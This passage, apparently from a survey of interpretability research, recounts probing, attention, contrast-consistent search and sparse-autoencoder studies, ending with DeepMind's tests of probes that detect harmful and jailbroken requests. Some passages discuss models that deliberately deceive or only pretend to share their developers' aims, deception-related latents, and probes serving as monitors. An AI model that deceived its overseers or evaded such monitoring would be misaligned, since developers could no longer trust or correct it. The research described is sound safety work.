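In the film-review network, removing the direction (1, −1) turns (7, 5) into (6, 6) and (8, 10) into (9, 9). The difference between the neurons is now zero for both reviews, so the network can no longer tell the reviews apart by tone. In a real model, removing one direction is rarely enough, so Elazar and colleagues trained a new probe on what remained, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label.

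Damage after a removal does not prove that the model used the property. A version of the film-review network that outputs only neuron A never compares the two neurons, yet its outputs would change from 7 and 8 to 6 and 9. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed an equal number of random directions. BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which it could see in this experiment, was about 94% before any removal:

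| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependencies | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Parts of speech, 45 labels | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Parts of speech, 12 labels | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

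Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much BERT's word predictions worsened when a property was removed. A probe could find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, but BERT predicted words slightly better without that information. Removing part-of-speech information did far more harm than removing random directions, and in some sentences BERT then replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final".

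The result for dependencies is weaker than some of the others, because removing them meant removing 738 of the 768 directions in a BERT activation, and removing that many at random was almost as harmful. The phrase boundaries may also matter elsewhere in the model. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing the boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point, and the middle layers depended on them more.

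Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved for a simplified model that a probe trained to find one concept can put some weight on features of a correlated concept, even when the first concept's features alone would give perfect accuracy. For example, if a model predicts people's professions from text, and profession is correlated with gender in the data, a probe for gender can also use features of profession. Removing the probe's direction then makes the model worse at predicting professions, and the drop in accuracy looks like evidence that the model relied on gender.

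A later re-test, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), supports this concern. In two of its three cases, removing random directions did more damage than the original removal method. Random removal did not do more damage than the two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, which also removed less unrelated information than the original.

These criticisms mainly weaken the cases in which removing information hurt performance. They weaken the phrase-boundary result less, since removing too much should have made BERT's predictions worse. Probes also sometimes find information that a model uses. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's activations, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects.

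### The parallel dispute over attention

Language researchers had a similar argument about attention weights, which many models compute to set how much they draw on each word. The weights add up to 1 and are easy to display over a sentence, so people often read them as explanations. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reported that the weights often had no correlation with gradient-based measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could produce equivalent predictions.

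Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first finding but not Jain and Wallace's interpretation of the second. Jain and Wallace had chosen the substitute weights separately for each text and left the rest of the model unchanged, so no trained model had produced those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that a single prediction can have several valid explanations.

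Wiegreffe and Pinter first replaced the attention weights with equal weights for every word. On one news task, the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, which suggests that attention hardly mattered there. They then trained whole models to produce unusual attention weights while making the same predictions as the originals. To test whether the unusual weights were informative, they used them to guide a simpler model that processed each word separately. On film reviews, the simpler model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the unusual ones. The original weights therefore captured something about which words mattered, though on one of the four tasks the unusual weights did just as well.

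Neither paper settled whether attention explains a prediction, and more recent work tends to be cautious. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why models sometimes use a word they have been told to avoid, treats attention as a sign of where information flows, not of whether the model uses that information. In its experiments, attention patterns were nearly identical whether or not the model avoided the word.

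### Searching for knowledge without labels

All the probes so far needed labels, which people can't supply when they want to know whether a model is telling the truth about something they can't check. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid labels by using logic. If "Are cats mammals? Yes" is true, then "Are cats mammals? No" is false, and the researchers expected few features other than truth to follow this pattern in a model.

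Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two statements, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and records the activation for each. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises

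[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero only when one of the probabilities is zero, which rules out answering 0.5 to everything. The result is a split of the questions into two groups, with no indication of which group has the answer "Yes", so Burns and colleagues tried both assignments and scored the more accurate one.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression trained on labels gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This seemed to be a first step towards separating the information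 inside a model from the answers it gives.

A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the CCS objective doesn't single out knowledge. A probe can instead track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter k. It assigns p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to questions that have the property, and the reverse to the rest. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the probe gets a perfect score on the objective while ignoring the truth.

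The proof doesn't show that training would ever find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this on real models. They asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive, and randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. CCS and two standard ways of grouping data without labels did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. The two standard methods mostly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed", and so did many CCS runs, some perfectly.

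In the next, less artificial experiment, the prompt for each review included a randomly chosen opinion from a character named Alice, and the methods recovered her opinion instead of the tone of the review. In another experiment, Alice always gave wrong answers about companies, and the prompt explained why. Almost half of the CCS probes reproduced Alice's wrong answers about companies but did well on other topics. They differed from the successful probes only in their random starting values. The two standard methods stayed accurate in that test.

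Farquhar and colleagues noted that a probe that seems to follow Alice's opinion may only be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice, which would not be knowledge either. They also found that CCS agreed with principal component analysis more often than the two methods' accuracy would predict. Principal component analysis looks for the direction of greatest variation and does not use logic. CCS probably owed much of its success to the paired statements and to truth being a prominent feature in the original datasets.

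*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes an attempt to remove distracting features before the search. Farquhar and colleagues expected a harder problem to remain, because a capable model can represent many people's beliefs, and each set can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge.

### What the doubts left standing

Supervised logistic regression worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, including those with the banana and Alice prompts. The activations still contained the right answers, and a probe could find them when trained on labelled examples.

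The doubts were about using probes to explain models. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) points out that an ordinary classifier is meant to perform well on real data, whereas researchers use a probing classifier to measure how easy a property is to decode. Detecting harmful requests requires only an ordinary classifier. A probe can do this even if it learned part of the task itself, or if the model ignores the information the probe uses. A misleading correlation does matter, because it may disappear when the requests change, but testing on new data can reveal this. Linear probes could therefore go on to outperform SAEs at such tasks and to serve as monitors for deployed models.

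By 2021, Belinkov had found few cases in which probing produced insights that helped improve models. In one, evidence that a language model's lower layers handle mostly local patterns led engineers to build a question-answering system whose lower layers process the question and the passage separately.

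## From neurons and circuits to sparse autoencoders, 2020–2024

A probe trained on labels can only find properties that somebody has thought to label. From 2020, the circuits researchers instead took a network apart and tried to find out what each piece did. At first the pieces were single neurons, but by 2024 they were latents, the entries in an SAE's learned dictionary. Researchers made this change because of theory and ratings of how understandable the pieces were, not because of any downstream test.

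### Circuits in an image classifier

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, compared their approach to the early use of microscopes in biology. Working at OpenAI on the image classifier InceptionV1, they made three claims that they called speculative. The first was that networks consist of understandable features, which correspond to directions and often to single neurons. The second was that weights connect these features into circuits, small parts of the network that people can also understand. The third was that similar features and circuits form in different networks, although the evidence for this was only anecdotal.

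Their most thoroughly tested example was a family of neurons that each detect curves at a different angle. When they generated images to activate one of these neurons, they got curves. When they rotated a photograph that activated it, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle began to respond.

The researchers could also see in the weights how the neuron worked. A simpler curve detector in an earlier layer connects to this neuron through a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each nearby position. The positive weights lie along a curve, so the neuron responds when short pieces of curve line up into a longer one. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights. The researchers then set the weights by hand to follow this description, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the originals.

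Other neurons were harder to interpret. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to activate it contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so Olah and colleagues concluded that it was not detecting something cats and cars have in common, though researchers reopened that question in 2026. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, so nobody can read the circuit from the weights.

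In one case, Olah and colleagues could see how neurons came to respond to both cars and dogs. One layer had a car neuron that responded to wheels below windows. The next layer had no such neuron and instead spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still tell them apart, and the network saves a neuron. They called this superposition.

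Olah and colleagues also chose what should count as evidence. They preferred the standards of natural science to the benchmarks or user studies that other researchers wanted. A person who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when someone edits its weights. The handmade curve detectors did well on a version of this test, which is a demanding check of whether an explanation is true but does not show whether it is useful for anything else.

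*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of polysemantic neurons in artificial networks from 2015 onwards and in brains from even earlier. It also describes attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, as polysemantic. Studying attention heads instead of neurons would therefore not have solved the problem.

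### More features than neurons

A single neuron can store two features if they are rarely present together. Suppose the features have non-negative values *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the neuron computes *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. A later layer can recover the first feature as ReLU(*h*) and the second as ReLU(−*h*). If only the first feature is present, with a value of 1, this correctly gives 1 and 0. If both are present with a value of 1, they cancel out and both results are 0. But if each feature is present in one input in a hundred, independently of the other, both are present in only one input in 10,000.

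Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn arrangements like this without being told to. They compressed a list of artificial features x into a smaller number of neurons and trained the network to recover the list:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. In one experiment, the network had five neurons and 20 features, some more important than others. When the features were present all the time, the network stored the five most important and ignored the rest. As the researchers made the features rarer, it stored more of them, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, as in the example above. A version without ReLU never stored more than five.

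Networks can also compute with features stored this way. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. The straightforward method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons would handle only 20 features. When the features were rare enough, the network represented more of them than it had neurons.

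These results showed that superposition can happen. The researchers had chosen the features themselves and made them rare, and they said it was very unclear how much of what they found would carry over to real networks. But they had a reason to expect superposition in language models, because these models contain information about many things that rarely come up, including people with little public presence.

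They suggested three ways of dealing with superposition: train networks that don't have it, find the directions in an ordinary network afterwards, or combine the two. Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, tried the first and gave it up. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why, using a network with a single on-off neuron. The network's input always has exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines the next word.

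- If the neuron responds only to A, the network predicts the next word perfectly a quarter of the time and has to guess among three words otherwise. Its average loss, the usual penalty for uncertain predictions, is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82.
- If the neuron responds to both A and B, the network always has to guess between two words. Its average loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

Training favours the neuron with two meanings because it gives a lower loss. This can happen without superposition, since the network doesn't store A and B separately. The group also trained networks in which only one neuron was active at a time, and found that the neurons were still polysemantic. That left the second approach, which was to look for directions in an already trained network.

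### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons

Meanwhile, OpenAI tried to explain neurons in bulk. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 text on which a neuron was active and had it write a short description of what activated the neuron. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activity on other text from the description alone. The closer the prediction was to the real activity, the higher the description scored, up to a maximum of 1.

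OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Just over 1,000 of the descriptions, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

Low scores may partly reflect the method, since GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did and a short description might not capture the rule a neuron follows. But the descriptions that scored well also had problems. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether a neuron responded to everything its description covered and to nothing else, and whether changing the neuron affected how the model handled that concept. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

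By this point the case against neurons included a good theoretical argument, many examples of polysemantic neurons and a set of poor scores. All of this evidence concerned how well people or GPT-4 could describe neurons. It left open whether neurons were worse than some alternative at tasks such as detecting harmful requests.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. Given an activation x with *n* numbers, the encoder computes a value for each of *M* latents:

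fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights and cᵢ is a learned constant, called a bias. A latent is on if its value is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents that are on:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, and together these directions form the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to make this loss as small as possible on average:

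‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term is the reconstruction error, measured as a squared distance. The second is a penalty on the latents' values, weighted by λ. Engineers would prefer to penalise the number of latents that are on, but that number changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly.

The penalty is needed because *M* is usually much larger than *n*. Without it, an SAE with two latents for each neuron, one for positive values and one for negative, could copy every activation perfectly, and researchers would learn nothing beyond the original neurons. The penalty pushes the SAE to reconstruct each activation from few latents. Researchers hope that this will recover the directions in which the network stores rare features, if it does store them as directions.

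In a small example, the activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three directions, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0)
d₂ = (−½, √3/2)
d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder ("tied weights"), and there are no biases. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −½ with any other direction.

| Activation | Latents before ReLU | Latents after ReLU | Rebuilt activation |
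|---|---|---|---|
| 2d₁ | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | 2d₁ |
| d₁ + d₂ | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 | ½(d₁ + d₂) |

The SAE recovers 2d₁ exactly because ReLU sets the other two latents' negative values to zero. With d₁ + d₂, each of the first two latents gets 1 from its own direction and −½ from the other, so the SAE turns on the right latents but reconstructs the activation at half its size.

Real SAEs usually have separate encoder weights, which could return d₁ + d₂ at full size. But if an encoder has no biases and recovers both 2d₁ and d₁ + d₂ exactly, using only the matching latents, it must leave latent 1 off when the activation is d₁ + d₃. Three directions in a plane have to interfere in some combinations, and the method depends on those combinations being rare.

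The penalty itself introduces an error, even when only one feature is present. Suppose the activation is 2d₁ and the first latent can take any value *f*. The loss is (2 − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is smallest at *f* = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the loss is lowest when the SAE outputs 1.8d₁ instead of 2d₁.

In 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind corrected this shrinkage in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Their gated SAE uses one step to determine whether a latent is active and another to set its value, and applies the penalty only to the first step. In typical settings, it needed half as many active latents as a standard SAE for a similar reconstruction.

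### A dictionary for a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues tested SAEs on a transformer, the design behind most language models. It had just one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations, and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely. An SAE's encoder is about as simple as a layer of the network. They had considered more powerful methods of finding directions, but worried that these might find features in the activations that the network couldn't use.

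One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the text where the latent was on and 98% of the text where it was strongly on. Switching the latent off made the network worse at predicting Arabic script, and holding it at a high value made the network generate Arabic script. No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, and the most similar one responded to a mixture of languages other than English. An SAE trained on a second network, with different initial random weights, had a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first.

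The researchers had picked this latent because it was easy to study, so they also compared random latents with random neurons. One of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, rated how interpretable each one was without knowing whether it was a latent or a neuron. Most studies had looked only at the inputs that activated a neuron most, which can make a polysemantic neuron seem to have one meaning, so Jermyn rated weaker activations too. A score above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which meant that Jermyn couldn't guess what the typical neuron represented.

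Latents also scored higher than neurons in an automated test. Anthropic's model Claude wrote a description of each latent or neuron, then used the description to judge which words the latent or neuron would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time on average for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Bricken and colleagues also ran a sanity check much like the one that some saliency maps had failed. They shuffled the network's weights and trained an SAE on the shuffled network. This SAE had many latents for single words, and others that seemed to respond to arbitrary collections of text. The researchers concluded that the original latents reflected more than patterns in the training text, but they compared the two sets of latents by inspection, without scoring them.

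To measure how much of the layer the SAE captured, they replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions. This increased the network's prediction loss by only 21% as much as setting the activations to zero did, a "loss recovered" of 79%. The largest dictionary reached 94.5%. They warned that the percentage could mislead, because the last few points might depend on a very large number of rare features.

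Larger dictionaries also raised the question of which latents were the right ones. The smallest dictionary had a single latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three. One responded more to letters, another responded more to digits, and the third responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text, a distinction the researchers hadn't thought to look for. If latents keep splitting as the dictionary grows, there may be no correct number of them.

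Other groups got similar results. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) came from a parallel project building on earlier work by Sharkey and others. Neel Nanda, then outside Anthropic, reproduced the main findings of *Towards Monosemanticity* on another one-layer model.

### Scaling up to Claude and GPT-4

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether SAEs would work on a model that people used. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model at the time. Fewer than 300 latents were active on a typical token (a word or part of a word), and the reconstructed activations accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the originals. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents were "dead", meaning they were never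 active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

The best-known latent activated on text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. When they held the latent at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

Other latents were more abstract. One activated on mistakes in computer code, such as a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Turning it up made the model report an error in correct code, and turning it far down made the model ignore a real error. Another latent responded to functions that add numbers. When the researchers forced it on for a function that multiplied 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returned a sum.

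These demonstrations are good evidence that the latents affect the model roughly as their descriptions suggest. They are weaker evidence that the descriptions are complete. Templeton and colleagues could measure whether the bridge was present when the latent was strongly active, but found it hard to measure in general whether a latent activated whenever its subject appeared.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also working on SAEs. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (June 2024), a team led by Leo Gao at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. The SAE kept only a fixed number of the strongest latents for each token, which set the sparsity directly and made the penalty unnecessary. Besides reconstruction, the team used measures such as whether latents matched features that researchers expected to find and whether each latent affected only a few of the model's predictions.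 These measures generally improved as the SAEs got larger.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in a progress update that its two main goals were to apply SAEs to larger models and to study how SAEs themselves work. In the summer of 2024 the company released *Gemma Scope*, a free collection of more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of two of its smaller Gemma 2 models. Most academic groups lacked the resources to train so many, so the release made it much easier for outsiders to study and test SAEs.

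By then, researchers mostly compared SAEs by plotting sparsity against reconstruction accuracy. One SAE counted as better than another if it rebuilt activations more accurately with the same number of active latents, or equally well with fewer. This made progress easy to see, although DeepMind's team later concluded that it had learned little from such scores. Templeton and colleagues used the training loss as a proxy for quality, which they called useful but imperfect.

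### The hope of checking every feature

Much of the enthusiasm for SAEs came from their possible use in safety. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. Behavioural tests can't establish this, because nobody can try every input. With a complete list of a model's features, researchers could examine each one and make claims about all of them. They might also find dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

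Elhage and colleagues pointed out that searching the list of features for a "deception" feature would not be enough, because a model that knows about the world has to represent deception, if only to understand a novel. They suggested more careful claims, such as that no feature related to deception takes part in certain circuits. Even with a complete dictionary of features, researchers would therefore still have to trace how the features interact.

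Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception, power-seeking, bias, flattery and dangerous content, and adjusting them changed the model's output. They warned against reading too much into this, since a model that represents the concept of lying does not necessarily lie.

Their dictionary was also far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text. Templeton and colleagues estimated from the pattern across the three SAEs that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion live latents, compared with about 12 million in their largest.

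An SAE can still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, one latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for New York State would together identify New York City. This makes an exhaustive check even harder, because a combination of latents that each look harmless could represent a dangerous concept.

### Early calls for practical tests

Some researchers were asking for evidence of usefulness before SAEs became popular. *Toward Transparent AI*, a 2022 survey by Räuker, Ho, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, reviewed more than 300 papers on methods for studying the insides of networks and called for more emphasis on debugging and benchmarks. Casper, who also led the study of planted trojans, went further in his 2023 series of posts, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, arguing that researchers should judge interpretability tools by whether they help engineers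 with practical problems.

SAE developers acknowledged that SAEs were hard to evaluate. Bricken and colleagues had long looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working and had found none satisfactory. Rajamanoharan and colleagues noted that an SAE could do well on sparsity and reconstruction without being useful, and that researchers had not agreed on how to test usefulness.

They used human ratings as a substitute. The raters, all either the paper's authors or their colleagues, judged 342 latents without knowing which kind of SAE most of them came from. On a scale from 0 to 2, gated SAEs scored 0.13 higher on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The large improvement in reconstruction had not made the latents clearly easier to understand.

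DeepMind's progress update came closer to a practical comparison. The team tried to build better steering directions from SAE latents than the ones other researchers had used. They succeeded in some cases but struggled to get any improvement in others.

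## Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines, and DeepMind's decision, 2024–2025

By late 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of its effort into SAEs without a clear way to tell how well they worked. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals, such as checking whether a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, they should already make some simpler task easier. They wanted a task they could score objectively, that other people cared about, and that gave SAEs a good chance of winning. They chose detecting harmful requests and published their results on 26 March 2025.

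### Why a few latents might generalise better

A linear probe on raw activations is "dense", meaning it can weight any of the several thousand numbers in an activation. An SAE only rewrites those numbers, with some error, so Smith and colleagues did not expect it to help with prompts like those in the training data, but they hoped it would help out of distribution.

Suppose the harmful prompts in a training set mention violence and also happen to end in a bracket. A dense probe can use both features, and will then make mistakes on new prompts that lack the bracket. A sparse probe can use only a few SAE latents, so the team expected it to use those for violence and danger, if the SAE had them, and to keep working when the formatting changed.

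This argument assumes that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, that the SAE has a clean latent for each, and that the probe will rely on genuine signs of that intent. But in the training data a bracket may predict the label just as well as a mention of violence, and the SAE may have a latent for brackets too. After the experiment, Smith and colleagues were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a dense probe on this kind of test.

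### Harmful requests in new disguises

The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, and trained its probes at layer 20, where they worked most reliably. It took the harmful training prompts from a public collection of harmful requests and the harmless ones from a collection of ordinary instructions. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model complied.

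The team made the task harder by adding jailbreaks, wordings designed to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, to some of the harmful requests. They also turned some harmful text into harmless requests, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The OOD prompts came from different collections and included two jailbreaks and two harmless tasks that did not appear in training. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind and 3,850 OOD examples.

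The metric was the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

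The dense linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the OOD data. No single SAE latent could fit the training data, but a set of about 20 fitted it and did almost perfectly on the validation data. These sparse probes did distinctly worse on the OOD prompts, where the team had expected them to have an advantage. Two ways of choosing the latents gave similar results.

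Smith and colleagues suspected that the poor results were partly due to their particular SAEs. The SAEs they had released for Gemma's chat model were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's replies. Fine-tuning them on real chats closed about half the gap to the dense probe, and in some cases the best single latent then performed nearly as well as the dense probe. Training new SAEs on chats from scratch worked about as well as fine-tuning. Adding the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

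The team also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations, which removed the restriction to a few latents. This barely reduced performance on the training and validation data, but it lowered the AUROC on the OOD data by 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with a fine-tuned one. The limit on the number of latents therefore cannot explain the whole gap, because the reconstruction had lost information that mattered on unfamiliar prompts.

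Several explanations remain possible. Harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts, so an SAE could represent each one correctly even though no small set of latents captures the whole mixture. The SAE may also have missed some of the concepts or learned them badly. Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these causes contributed. They still counted the result against SAEs, because people want to detect harmful intent whether or not the model represents it as a basic concept.

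The linear probe may need further adjustment to work as a filter, despite its near-perfect AUROC. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while a filter needs a cut-off. If harmful prompts in a new dataset score 0.3 and 0.4 and harmless ones 0.1 and 0.2, the AUROC is a perfect 1, but a filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would catch none of the harmful ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that cut-offs for harmful-request probes did not carry over from one dataset to another. On an independent set of prompts, its probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. DeepMind's OOD data also contained such prompts, so the near-perfect score may depend on the particular prompts or model.

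### The question-mark latent

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team checked the data and found that the harmless prompts included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks.

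The team removed this and other formatting differences before running the final comparison. This helped the dense probe too, since it would presumably have learned the same false clues and done worse on new prompts. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that this tilted the comparison slightly against SAEs, because it didn't count their role in improving the probe's training data. They thought they could probably have found the problem without SAEs, given more time, but weren't certain that they would have noticed it using linear probes alone.

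### Probing on 113 datasets

One task may suit SAEs badly. A month before DeepMind's announcement, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported a much broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. These ranged from easy ones, such as spotting a particular phrase, to hard ones, such as telling from a headline whether the article appeared on a newspaper's front page. They also used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and repeated the main experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs made by a different group.

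They tested whether adding SAE probes would help someone who already had the usual methods. For each task, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. They picked the one that did best on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes with 16 or 128 latents to the candidates and repeated the selection. Any improvement in test AUROC would be the practical benefit of having SAEs.

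With plenty of balanced data, the selection picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score went down slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to do poorly here, so they also tried conditions in which a dense probe might struggle:

- In the tests with scarce data, they used between 2 and 1,024 training examples. Adding SAE probes gave no average improvement at any size.
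- In the tests with unbalanced data, between 5% and 95% of the examples were positive. Again there was no average improvement.
- In the tests with noisy data, they gave up to half of the training examples the wrong label. Validation data with wrong labels can't be trusted to pick the best method, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe had no advantage on average.
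- In the tests with shifted data, the test examples for eight tasks differed in kind from the training examples, for instance by being in another language. Logistic regression generally did better than the SAE probe.

One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room", and the SAE had a latent for mentions of living rooms. The latent's AUROC was 0.99 on English text but fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. A person reading the latent's description would have had no reason to expect this failure.

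The researchers also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs improved the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, but their slightly better probing results were not statistically significant. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, a later audit, found that one version of sparse probing was the most reliable SAE metric it tested, though even that version separated variants of the same design poorly.

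### Gains that disappeared

Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels had reached the opposite conclusion in an earlier post, originally titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" They reported that SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of their comparisons, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. With 30% of the labels wrong, SAE probes beat the baselines on more than 40% of the datasets.

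However, a method can win often without being useful. Two equally good methods will each win on some datasets by luck, so anyone who picks the winner after seeing the test scores will seem to gain from having both. In practice, people have to choose before they see those scores. When the researchers chose using validation data, they could no longer reliably tell when the SAE probe would be better, and *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* attributes some of the early successes to chance.

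SAE probes also gained from using the whole prompt. Most of the probes in the study used only the last token's activation, and SAE probes of this kind won on 2.2% of datasets. When the researchers instead took each latent's highest value anywhere in the text (max-pooling), the SAE win rate rose to 19.6%, but the rival probes still used only the last token. After the researchers added a baseline that learned which tokens to draw on, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

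They had also hoped that SAEs would be uniquely good at finding faults in datasets. In a collection of text written by people and by ChatGPT, an SAE latent for punctuation separated the two groups fairly well because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. But an ordinary logistic regression probe revealed the same flaw. When the researchers ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

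The remaining case is more favourable to SAEs. One latent responded to ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known grammar dataset had labelled grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the original labels. Logistic regression could also pick out suspicious labels, but where the models and the dataset disagreed, the latent agreed with the models considerably more often. Over all the sentences, the two methods were about equally accurate, so the latent must have made more mistakes where the models and the dataset agreed.

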